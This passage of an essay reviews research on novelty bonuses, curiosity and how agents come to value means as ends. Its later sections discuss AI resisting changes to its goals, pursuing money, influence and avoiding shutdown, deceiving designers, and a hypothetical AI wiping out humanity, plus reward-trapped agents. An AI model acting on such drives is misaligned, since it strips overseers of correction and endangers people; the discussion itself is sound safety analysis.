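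In some Frozen Lake trials, the agent found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring. This is roughly how an agent should behave if it explores only as a means to reach the goal, although exploring longer might have revealed a shorter route. The agent also never had to find its first rewards by itself, because its training data came entirely from random actions and the researchers filled its memory with random play before each test.

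### When exploring costs reward first

Task reward can also teach an agent not to explore, even when exploring could earn it more reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, illustrate this with a row of slot machines. The first always pays 0.5 and the others pay 0 on average, though the best of them usually pays more than 0.5. Early in training, an agent that finds a better machine hasn't yet learned to return to it. Trying other machines therefore lowers its total reward on average, and training makes it avoid them. As a result, it never learns to use what it finds, which would have made exploring worthwhile.

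The researchers tested RL², a standard method that trains a single network that has memory and rewards it for its total over all rounds. In four of five runs, it learned to play only the first machine, which earned exactly 50 points in 100 pulls. When they changed that machine to give 0 points, the same method explored and did well.

Their own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. One learns to maximize reward in the current episode. The other learns to produce episodes that improve the first policy's later performance, regardless of how much reward those episodes bring. After training, the program tries different numbers of exploratory episodes and keeps the number that gives the highest total reward. On the slot machines, First-Explore averaged 127.7 points, compared with 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling.

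In a harder task, rewards between −4 and 2 are hidden around a dark room, and the agent sees only its own coordinates. The first visit to a reward location gives −1 on average. One location in three is worth revisiting, and those give 1 on average, so each first visit adds about 1/3 to every later episode and needs more than three of them to produce a net gain. First-Explore averaged 2.0 over ten episodes. RL² and VariBAD, another method without a bonus, averaged 0.2, and their agents hardly moved. In a maze where most of the treasures were traps, the agents from both methods learned to spin on the spot.

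Norman and Clune also tested HyperX, which gives a novelty bonus that shrinks to zero during training. This comes close to the missing experiment, since agents trained with and without a novelty bonus then faced newly generated rooms without one. In the dark rooms, HyperX agents moved a lot more than the others, but mostly over ground they had already covered, and they averaged −0.2. In the maze, they moved little in four of five runs. If the bonus left a drive to seek new places, it was weak. But the methods may differ in other ways, and the bonus reached zero only as training ended, so the results can't show how long any such drive would last.

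First-Explore passes the stopping test only on average. It switches from exploring to exploiting after a fixed number of episodes (two in the dark rooms), so it would explore a second time even if the first episode had found everything worth having. Norman and Clune suggest training a classifier to decide when to switch. They also warn that the exploring policy has no incentive to avoid penalties, so a robot cook trying a new recipe might make mistakes that endanger people.

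### A learned reward that stops paying for novelty

Designers normally write the formula for an intrinsic reward by hand. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues instead trained a network to produce the reward. The network takes the agent's entire history as input and outputs a reward for each step, and the agent learns from that reward alone. An outer training process adjusts the network so that agents trained on its output collect more task reward over a lifetime of many episodes. Each lifetime starts with a new, randomly initialized agent, so only the reward function carries over.

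In one test, each lifetime lasted 200 episodes, and an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout a lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward favoured places the agent hadn't visited until it found the goal, then favoured going straight back there. A count-based bonus and a prediction-error bonus also drew agents to new places, but they kept doing so after the goal was found, which interfered with collecting the reward.

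The learned reward was also selective. In another test, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values in each lifetime. The learned reward led the agent to visit A and C once each and then return repeatedly to the better one. From the start, it discouraged visits to B, which could never be the best choice. A novelty bonus would have rewarded visiting B too, because B was just as unfamiliar as the others.

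In a third test, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward for the current habit turned negative, and the agent's choices became more varied. The agent then adapted faster than agents with the other rewards. It stopped exploring when exploration was useless and resumed when it could help again, which is stronger evidence that exploration was a means than stopping alone would be.

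These agents never received the task reward, though. They learned to visit new places only because those visits were rewarded. The outer process linked novelty to the task by keeping a reward for novelty only where it led to more task reward. So the stopping test applies here to the agent and its reward function together, and it doesn't show whether the agent alone treats novelty as a means.

Stopping exploration at the right time in these worlds also does not guarantee doing so elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward function had learned that there is only one goal. In a building with a second, better goal, it would presumably end exploration too early.

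### Curiosity that ends with an answer

Language models can learn a similar restraint. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ten groups of text-based tasks that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. The model usually made 20 attempts at each task. Training then made the quickest successful attempt more likely relative to one that failed or took many more turns. It did not reward asking questions in itself, and an unnecessary question counted against the attempt because it used up a turn.

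After training on all ten groups, the model's average success rate rose by 47 per cent of its original level, and it needed fewer turns. To test transfer, the researchers trained further models, leaving out one group each time. Success rose from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent on a slot-machine task absent from training, but barely improved on the code-breaking game Mastermind. The slot-machine task allows a fixed number of pulls before the model has to name the best machine, so this result shows that the model used its pulls better, but not when it would choose to stop. Its use of fewer turns in other games is better evidence that it wasn't asking questions for their own sake.

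Tajwar and colleagues contrast this with intrinsic motivation. Their model should gather only the information it needs for the task. A related idea in psychology is specific curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of information. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) list "cessation when satisfied" among its properties. For example, someone reading a murder mystery stops wondering who the killer is once they find out, and doesn't reread that page for the same satisfaction.

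Ady and colleagues found little direct evidence that curiosity ends once it is satisfied, though the idea is plausible. In a 2019 experiment, people looked at a blurred picture, and those who were not then shown the clear version reported more curiosity than those who were. In another study, though, people who had been curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had learned the first answer. Ady and colleagues see no contradiction, because the second question starts a new episode of curiosity. They also point out that people seek out the experience of curiosity by buying mystery novels and puzzles. Curiosity about each question may end with its answer while the person keeps looking for new questions, so a test of whether curiosity stops can give one result for a single question and another for curiosity in general.

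Their demonstration agent behaves in a similar way. It lives on a grid with no task reward, and one square, which they compare to a bookshop, makes it curious about a target elsewhere. While the agent is curious, it follows a temporary set of values that lead straight to the target. On arrival, the program deletes these values and the curiosity ends. But the squares the agent crossed while curious also gain lasting value, through the update

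V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) − C(s) ]

C(s) is the temporary value, which is negative away from the target. If the lasting values start at zero and α = 0.01, one visit to a square where C is −3 raises its lasting value by 0.03. The bookshop gains the most because the agent always sets out from there, so the agent learns to go back for more curiosity.

This caused trouble on a wide grid. In one run of 5,000 steps, the agent visited the bookshop only twice and spent most of its time in an area it had earlier crossed on the way to a target. Ady and colleagues note that the value of such areas fades far too slowly. With no reward, no active curiosity and γ = 0.9, a visit to a square whose neighbours have the same value removes only 0.01 × 0.1, or a thousandth, of that value, so halving it would take about 700 visits. The agent's curiosity had ended on time, but it stayed in the area because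 of the stored value. An observer who applied the stopping test would wrongly conclude that it was still curious.

In a position paper, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that today's language-model agents are not curious. Their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first curiosity reward. In their view, an agent that writes many varied hypotheses and tests them in any order is only sampling from a fixed distribution. A curious agent would predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions, choose actions for what it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned when its context window (the text the model can currently read) is gone. An agent with open-ended curiosity would also decide for itself what to investigate.

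A language model does learn from the text in its context, and its predictions improve as that text grows. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet their first two conditions, but they answer that the expected improvement doesn't guide the choice of action and that the improvement disappears along with the text. I think the point about action is the stronger one, and it is the one that bears on motive.

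Someone who forgets each day's discoveries overnight can still be curious the next day, so losing what one has learned does not show a lack of curiosity.

They also propose a behavioural test for this condition. Given several actions of similar value for the task, a curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers switch off the agent's intrinsic signal. The test does not require the information to be useful. Tajwar and colleagues call a model curious if it learns what the task requires and no more, while Amayuelas and colleagues use the word only for an agent that acts in order to learn. The stopping test separates the two, because only an agent of the first kind has to stop when learning more would no longer help with the task.

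### People searching for a better prize

The most informative stopping test so far involved people. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 participants and analysed the choices of 57. Each participant clicked through a network of 61 states, shown as pictures on a screen. Three of the pictures were prizes. Every other picture had three disks below it, and each disk led to another picture or back to the same one.

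Six pictures formed a path to a prize, and two were traps that made people start the path again. The other 50 made up a random region with no prizes, which people could enter from the fourth picture on the path. Inside it, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to a random picture in the region. The region worked much like a television with a remote control, the kind of noise that many artificial agents get stuck on.

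Participants knew that the three prizes were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They had to find a prize five times and would receive the sum. In practice they always reached the same prize, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The program randomly chose which of the three amounts that prize was worth. After the first success, the 21 people who had found 2 francs had good reason to look for a better prize, the 19 who had found 3 francs had less reason, and the 17 who had found 4 francs had none.

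Participants learned to avoid the traps during the first search, before anyone had earned anything. The share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second, and the share they spent in the random region rose by about as much.

In the four later searches, people with a better prize took fewer steps and spent less of their time in the random region. Both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the size of the prize. People would behave this way if they sought novelty as a means of finding a better prize. But some people in the 4-franc group still explored the random region, although they had already found the largest prize. The 2-franc group did have a reason to search, but its searches didn't get shorter from the second to the fifth. They would have if people had gradually worked out that there was nothing to learn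 in the region.

To check whether some participants had been lost, the researchers asked them after the fifth search to draw the connections between the pictures. All three groups did far better than chance, and at least 75 per cent of participants drew each link on the path correctly. But only 30 of the 57 drew the whole path, and the 4-franc group had the lowest average score. The drawings also don't show what participants knew during the second search. Some of the apparently pointless exploration may have been an attempt to find the way back.

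The result may be an underestimate. The researchers excluded four people, three of them in the 4-franc group, for taking more than three times their group's average number of steps in the later searches, which they regarded as a sign of inattention. Those people may have been inattentive, but people who kept exploring for its own sake would also have taken extra steps.

### A model with a reward for novelty

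Modirshanechi and colleagues then asked which kind of learning agent would make the same choices. All their candidates learned one set of values from the prizes and, if they had an intrinsic reward, a second set from that. They chose actions according to a weighted sum:

β₁ × value from prizes + β₂ × value from intrinsic reward

One candidate received an intrinsic reward for novelty, one for surprise and one for information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its value estimates started out optimistic, so it represents exploration purely as a means to the prizes.

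The novelty reward was −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of all visits so far that went to state s. Suppose someone has made 200 clicks, half of them in the random region. Each of the region's 50 pictures has about two visits, or 1 per cent of the total, and a novelty of 4.6 (using natural logarithms). A picture on the path with 20 visits has a novelty of 2.3. After 2,000 clicks in the same proportions, both figures are unchanged, whereas a bonus such as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, would have shrunk to about a third of its earlier value. So this measure keeps rewarding visits to the random region, while information gain fades as the agent learns how the region works.

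The novelty model best predicted the choices of most participants, with information gain a distant second. It also ranked first within each prize group. It predicted more than 40 per cent of individual clicks in the first search and more than 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In simulations, it came closest to the human results across 43 summary statistics, such as the share of time spent in the random region.

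That is evidence that optimism about prizes, at least in the form the researchers tested, isn't the whole explanation. Their model doesn't explain why exploration fell as prospects fell, because they fitted the weights β₁ and β₂ separately for each prize group after the first search. The model has 27 adjustable parameters, and they describe it as a way to summarise the data. They don't claim it reproduces what happens in people's minds.

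People don't always keep exploring after they find a reward. In an earlier experiment, *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) gave 12 participants a smaller network with a single goal and no random region. The first search took 118 clicks on average, compared with about 10,000 for random choice, and novelty again explained the choices better than surprise did. After finding the goal once, participants returned to it in fewer than 20 clicks. When the researchers secretly swapped two pictures, participants explored again, for 68 clicks on average.

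In that network, the least visited pictures were the ones nearest the goal, so seeking novelty led people to it, much as new rooms lead to points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. People also had no better prize to hope for and no endless supply of rarely seen pictures. Together, the two experiments suggest that novelty-seeking can look like a sensible means to a reward until the environment offers novelty that doesn't lead to one.

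### New pictures and higher starting values

In an earlier brain-imaging study, *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) estimated how much money novelty was worth to people. Participants chose repeatedly among four landscape pictures, each with its own fixed chance of paying one pound. From time to time, another picture replaced one of the four. Participants had seen half of the pictures beforehand, in a separate task without payments. The unfamiliar pictures were no more likely to pay than the familiar ones, and participants knew equally little about the chances of either.

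The choices of the 15 participants fitted a model in which an unfamiliar picture started with a value of 41 pence and a familiar one with 37, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. This bonus is an optimistic starting value, as used in reinforcement learning, and it wears off with experience. With a learning rate of 0.2, each choice of a picture removes a fifth of the remaining bonus, so about half is left after three choices. The size of the effect varied considerably between people, and for some it was negative.

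Scans showed a matching signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds when rewards are better or worse than expected. Activity in overlapping parts of this region tracked both the ordinary prediction error and the extra part due to the higher starting values. The novelty part was stronger in people whose choices favored new pictures more strongly. Such scans show only correlations, and Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that the preference could arise elsewhere in the brain and only be reflected in the ventral striatum.

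The researchers suggest that the brain uses unfamiliarity as a shortcut for uncertainty. In everyday life, the value of an option that looks new is usually unknown, so the option is worth trying. In the experiment, looking new did not make an option's value more uncertain, yet people still gave up a little reward to choose options that looked new. Marketers can exploit the same shortcut by selling an old product in a new package.

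This need not conflict with the later experiment, where the model with high starting values did worse than the one with a novelty reward. Wittmann and colleagues only compared equal starting values with unequal ones, and didn't test a reward that people collect each time they meet something new. Such a reward would also have been hard to detect in their task, because each picture stayed for about 20 trials and soon became familiar, whereas rarely seen pictures kept coming in the random region.

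Neither experiment is a human version of withdrawing a novelty bonus. The 4-franc group lost any outside reason to explore, but the experiment did not remove whatever internal reward the participants get from novelty. These participants resemble an agent that has collected all the points it can reach while its bonus is still on, such as the one that kept jumping over the skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their behaviour is evidence of a drive that acts without an incentive from the task, but it does not show whether a drive can outlast the reward that trained it. Testing that in people would require participants whose internal response to novelty had stopped while their habits of exploring remained.

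## What novelty bonuses show about instrumental value in general

Novelty is one of many things that an agent may come to pursue because they tend to lead to reward. Keys, tools, money and access to a computer system are others. They have instrumental value, the value something has as a means to something else, and all of them can turn up where they lead to nothing. If a trained system pursues them there too, it has given them generalised instrumental value. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

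1. Training gives a high value to a kind of state because such states tend to lead to reward.
2. The value attaches to features that these states share, not to each state separately.
3. The same features occur where the original reason for valuing them fails.
4. Nothing corrects the value there.
5. The system acts on the value.

Together, these five premises imply that the system pursues the means where it no longer serves the end. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. That figure is for a single kind of means, though, and a system trained on many tasks has learned to value many kinds.

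### How a means gets its value

Q-learning routinely assigns value to actions that are only a means to reward. Suppose an agent trains in buildings where a key opens a door with a task reward of 10 behind it. With γ = 0.9, picking up the key two steps before the reward has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, although the key itself earns nothing.

Agents with a novelty bonus are a less clear example. Their value estimates for unfamiliar rooms are high mainly because the designer rewarded them for entering such rooms, and would have been high even if no new room had ever led to points. Rentschler and Roberts's language model, which learned to explore Frozen Lake from task reward alone, fits the premise better.

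Training can also credit an outcome to the wrong thing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses this in *The technical alignment problem* (revised in January 2026), part of an online series on brain-like AI. In his example, Tessa punches someone, who mistakes her for her twin, Jessa, and becomes wary of Jessa. Similarly, an agent that always finds its reward behind a door with a torch beside it may come to value torches. It would then pursue something useless, but not something that had once been useful, because the torch was never a means to anything.

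Limited computation is a reason to expect even systems that plan to store values for means, rather than work out the use of everything afresh. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that a chess player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as this helps to win. A program that could search every line of play to the end would not need to estimate what a queen is worth. Real programs can't search that far, so they have to estimate the value of positions before the end of the game.

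Once a network holds such values, it will probably spread them to similar states. The shared-weight example showed how this could happen with novelty, and C-BET's policy did explore apartments it had never seen. It is much less certain which features the value attaches to. Byrnes notes that many value functions fit the same history of rewards and differ only in new situations. If a system loses reward whenever someone catches it lying, it may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about curiosity in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). An AI rewarded for acts that look curious may learn a notion of curiosity that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. An agent with a novelty bonus could likewise have learned to value closed doors.

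The network may also learn when the means is useful. If some of the training buildings had had no locks, the agent could have learned that a key is worth 8.1 near a locked door and nothing elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward made a similar distinction by discouraging visits to an unfamiliar object that could never be the best choice. Varying how useful a means is during training is probably the most direct way to stop its value from generalising too far, but the designer has to know which means to vary.

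### Where the means stops working

The evidence from novelty most strongly supports the claim that the valued features also occur where they are useless. Television static is always new, but an agent learns nothing from watching it, and the random region in the human study contained no prizes.

Money and access may be different, because they help with almost any goal. Byrnes describes this as instrumental convergence. A system that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to invent a better solar cell both do better if they have money and influence and nobody shuts them down. The more goals a means helps with, the fewer situations there are in which pursuing it helps with none, which makes it harder to tell whether a system wants it for its own sake. People around the system may object to it pursuing money or access whether or not it does.

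Nothing corrects the value in a frozen system, such as Morere and Ramos's agents. The agent in the two-room example was still learning and needed only seven visits to correct it. The setup made this easier, because the episode ended as soon as the agent entered the unrewarding room and the whole error showed up at once.

An agent with a key can keep expecting a locked door around the next corner. Suppose it enters a building without locks, where it could take a reward of 5 at any time and end the episode. Its network predicts a return of 9 for carrying on with the key, wherever the agent is. After an unrewarded step, the target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate drops only from 9 to 8.91. The estimate takes 59 such steps to fall below 5. If carrying on with the key ended the episode each time, the target would be 0 and the estimate would fall below 5 after six attempts.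 With γ = 0.99, the 59 steps become almost 590. A means that is expected to bring reward at some unspecified later time can thus keep its value for a long time, even in a system that never stops learning.

Designers can also correct an agent's behavior themselves. In what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop, researchers train an agent, watch what it does and, if they dislike the result, change the reward or the environment and try again. He expects this to fail for systems that plan well enough to anticipate it, because a system that has a goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal. No experiment with novelty bonuses tests this prediction, because none of the agents could anticipate being retrained.

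A high value also has to exceed the values of the alternatives before it affects behaviour. The key agent takes the reward of 5 as soon as its estimate for the key drops to 4.97. Whitney and colleagues' task policy never acts on novelty, because it learned from task reward alone.

Even if all five premises hold, the system may not want the means for its own sake. Byrnes compares someone who wants to stay alive because life is wonderful with someone old, sick and exhausted who refuses to die before finishing a novel. The key agent resembles a novelist who has finished the book without realising it. It expects a reward that isn't there and would stop if it estimated task reward accurately, whereas an agent with a learned drive would continue. Pursuing a useless means is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a learned drive.

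### How novelty differs from keys and money

Designers add novelty bonuses as a means to task reward, but the training signal rewards novelty directly, just as it rewards points. A key in a game is different because its value to the agent is learned from the task reward it leads to, and that value falls when the reward no longer follows. Novelty bonuses are therefore weak evidence that agents come to overvalue ordinary means.

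The same difference makes the value an agent places on keys more likely to persist than the value it places on novelty once the designer withdraws the bonus. Further training without the bonus can teach the agent to value novelty less. Keys lead to reward until the last step of training, so the agent still values them just as highly when it enters the building without locks. If an agent stopped valuing novelty after the bonus ended, that would not be good evidence that it would also stop valuing keys.

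Visiting a place also uses up its novelty, whereas a key can be reused and money can accumulate. An agent that overvalues novelty has to keep moving to get more of it, but one that overvalues money can stay in one place and collect it. In this respect, overvaluing other means looks worse than overvaluing novelty. But novelty-seeking takes an agent to places where it has little experience and its estimates are least reliable. A disappointment in one new room may also do little to lower the agent's estimate for the next, while disappointments with money probably lower much the same estimate each time.

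Finally, a designer knows the formula for the bonus and can log each bonus an agent receives, set the bonus to zero, and train a control group without it. There is no comparable list of the means a system has learned to value from its tasks. To discover that an agent overvalues keys, a researcher has to suspect it and build an environment where keys are useless. This makes novelty convenient to study, but success in removing novelty-seeking would make the general problem look easier than it is. If researchers failed despite these advantages, that would suggest that an agent's attachment to other means is at least as hard to remove.

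### A reward function that treats a means as an end

Some designers reward means other than novelty, and people who rate an agent's behaviour may unknowingly cause it to be rewarded for such means too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out in a world with three states. The agent waits in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, which gives −1. There it can stay or continue to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

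With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a round trip takes an average of 100 steps of waiting, plus one step in each of the other two states. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. Staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible.

Suppose the training reward function is correct except that it gives 1 instead of −1 for the instrumental state. A round trip then earns a reward of 21 over 102 steps.

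| Policy | True reward per step | Faulty reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making round trips | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that learns perfectly from the faulty reward stays in the instrumental state forever. The faulty reward still gives 20 for the terminal goal, far more than for any other state, but each visit requires a long wait.

Marklund and colleagues measure how far such a reward function confuses means with ends by writing it as a mixture, apart from a constant and a change of scale:

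faulty reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × value

A state's value includes what the agent can expect to earn later. In this example, starting in the instrumental state is worth 18.6 more than starting in the common state. With w = 0.1, the instrumental state therefore gets 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96, close to the 1 in the table. The agent gets stuck once w is above about 6 per cent. When M is large and ε small, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so with M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000 it is only 0.2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the best policy under the faulty reward is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

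An agent gets trapped in the instrumental state only when the training signal rewards it with that state's high value again at every step it stays. More training then doesn't help, because staying does maximize the training reward. The high value alone doesn't trap the agent. Under the true reward, an agent with accurate estimates also rates the instrumental state 18.6 above the common state, but it goes there for what comes next and then leaves. It rates moving on 1.2 higher than staying, because each extra step there subtracts 1 from the reward and delays the next round trip.

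A novelty bonus on the instrumental state would put the agent in the same position, though perhaps only temporarily. With the true reward of −1, staying is the better choice while the bonus exceeds about 1.2. A constant bonus of 2 keeps the agent there forever. A bonus of 10/√n, where n is the number of steps spent in the state, drops below 1.2 after 70 steps, and the agent can then return to its round trips. An episodic bonus would reset and keep the agent there again in the next episode.

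Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward, but people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, someone may well prefer a clip that ends near the key, even if neither clip contains any points. Marklund and colleagues consider people who judge a clip by its reward plus the value of its final state. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the data are unlimited and link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant. The confusion is then complete (w = 1), and in the three-state world with ε = 1/100, the agent gets stuck for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

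This seems to have happened in practice. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to the key, receiving high learned reward as it went up, and then stayed on the top rung. In *Private Eye*, another agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window without catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues consider this case less clear because the agent sometimes jumped and missed, so the learned reward may have counted a near miss as a success.

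Marklund and colleagues expect the problem when a high-reward state is hard to reach often and the agent can stay in another state that has high value but low reward. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with compulsive habits. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a useful early step, so a learned reward function is likely to reward it. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist might keep asking for one-minute efforts and never build up to longer ones. *Goal Hijacking*'s comparison of a final goal with endless small bonuses has the same structure. However, the theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward functions.

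Potential-based shaping avoids the trap by rewarding changes in value. In the three-state world with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, ignoring discounting, the agent would get an extra 18.6 for entering the instrumental state, 1.2 for then reaching the terminal goal and −19.8 for returning to the common state. These extra rewards add up to zero over a round trip, and staying put earns none. A designer can therefore reward progress towards a goal without making progress an end in itself, but needs to know which part of the reward represents progress, and doesn't know this when a person's choices mix progress with ends.

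### Whether a capable mind has to be curious

A designer who adds a novelty bonus has already decided to reward exploration. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers capable AI more generally in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023). He distinguishes the useful behaviour of investigating whatever is surprising from the drive that evolution used to produce it in humans, and from the enjoyment of curiosity for its own sake. An AI needs the behaviour to achieve anything difficult, but it doesn't follow that it will have the drive, and still less that it will care about discovery as an end. Soares thinks people confuse these when they argue, as he often hears, that an AI would have to be curious because it couldn't learn otherwise.

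*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a mind could instead estimate the value of information and investigate only when that exceeds the value of the resources required. Its example is an odd patch of ground that might hide treasure. If one such patch in 1,000 hides something worth 5,000 and digging uses resources worth 2, digging gains 5 − 2 = 3 on average, so the mind digs. If digging uses resources worth 10, it doesn't. The mind needs no reason to suspect this patch, because it can learn from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth investigating when doing so takes few resources.

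The supplement compares giving such a mind a love of discovery to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and might leave them opening and closing the door without getting in. The supplement also describes a hypothetical superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then pass the stopping test by making the best one in all the other galaxies until the end of time.

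Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, supported Soares in a reply that is also on Branwen's site as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Branwen thinks curiosity emerges only where it increases reward, which requires an environment with something worth learning and an agent with a memory and enough time to profit from what it learns. This fits Rentschler and Roberts's results. Branwen adds that a large population of agents could explore without any member being curious if the agents shared their experience and each one acted on a fixed hypothesis until it succeeded or failed.

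Branwen also says even ε-greedy exploration works surprisingly well. That holds where data are easy to collect and mistakes are recoverable, but not in the Deep Sea corridor. The point about existing data is stronger, because a system that learns from a vast record of what people have already tried can benefit from their curiosity without being curious itself. GPT-4 became capable with no curiosity drive in its design.

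Another commenter objected that a mind has to become superintelligent before it can plan its way to curious behaviour, and that a curiosity drive is an effective way to get there. Byrnes argues the same in *Two subsystems*, an earlier part of his series. An AI that already knows a lot about the world can look for surprises because it has learned from experience that this helps with goals such as inventing a better solar cell, but an AI that starts from nothing has no such experience. Byrnes therefore expects that designers will need a curiosity drive early in training and can switch it off later. He doubts that curiosity alone would be enough even at the start, since an agent might study the shapes of clouds for ever and ignore people and technology. It would probably also need a drive that directs its attention, as newborns seem to have for faces.

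Byrnes points to *Montezuma's Revenge* as evidence that agents need such drives. The game does suggest that when rewards are rare, an agent trained from scratch needs directed exploration at some point in training. But the agent that designers eventually use need not have received a bonus itself, as Mhammedi and Cohan's record score shows.

Byrnes also treats the drive as a danger. In *The technical alignment problem*, he imagines an AI so curious about the digits of π that it wipes out humanity to make room for more computers. Switching the drive off in time should prevent this and even make the AI more capable, but he sees no easy way to find the right moment. Designers might have to find it by trial and error, with systems that could be trying to deceive them.

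Soares and Byrnes both think that an advanced AI could seek information purely as a means, and neither expects an AI's curiosity to make it good for people. They differ mainly on whether a curiosity drive is likely to be part of the AI's training. Soares's argument rules out inferring that an AI will value curiosity because curiosity is useful, but the five-premise argument relies instead on what training has rewarded. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* allows for this in a note, which says that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information.

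The supplement says that an AI with such a drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible for stored value, because an agent that wants only task reward, and can see that seeking out new rooms reduces that reward, has good reason to drop the habit. It is less plausible for a learned drive. The supplement argues that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse a change that made it want happiness, because it would judge the change by the number of cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that had come to value discovery for its own sake would count the loss of discovery against the replacement. The supplement allows for this by limiting its prediction to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to keep the drive.

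In a reply to Soares's essay, one commenter describes a human version of this. The commenter sees the survival instinct as evolution's means of spreading genes, but doesn't care about spreading genes and still prefers not to die. Learning what the instinct was for doesn't weaken it, and having a million offspring wouldn't make death acceptable to the commenter, who could be persuaded to die only for something they value.
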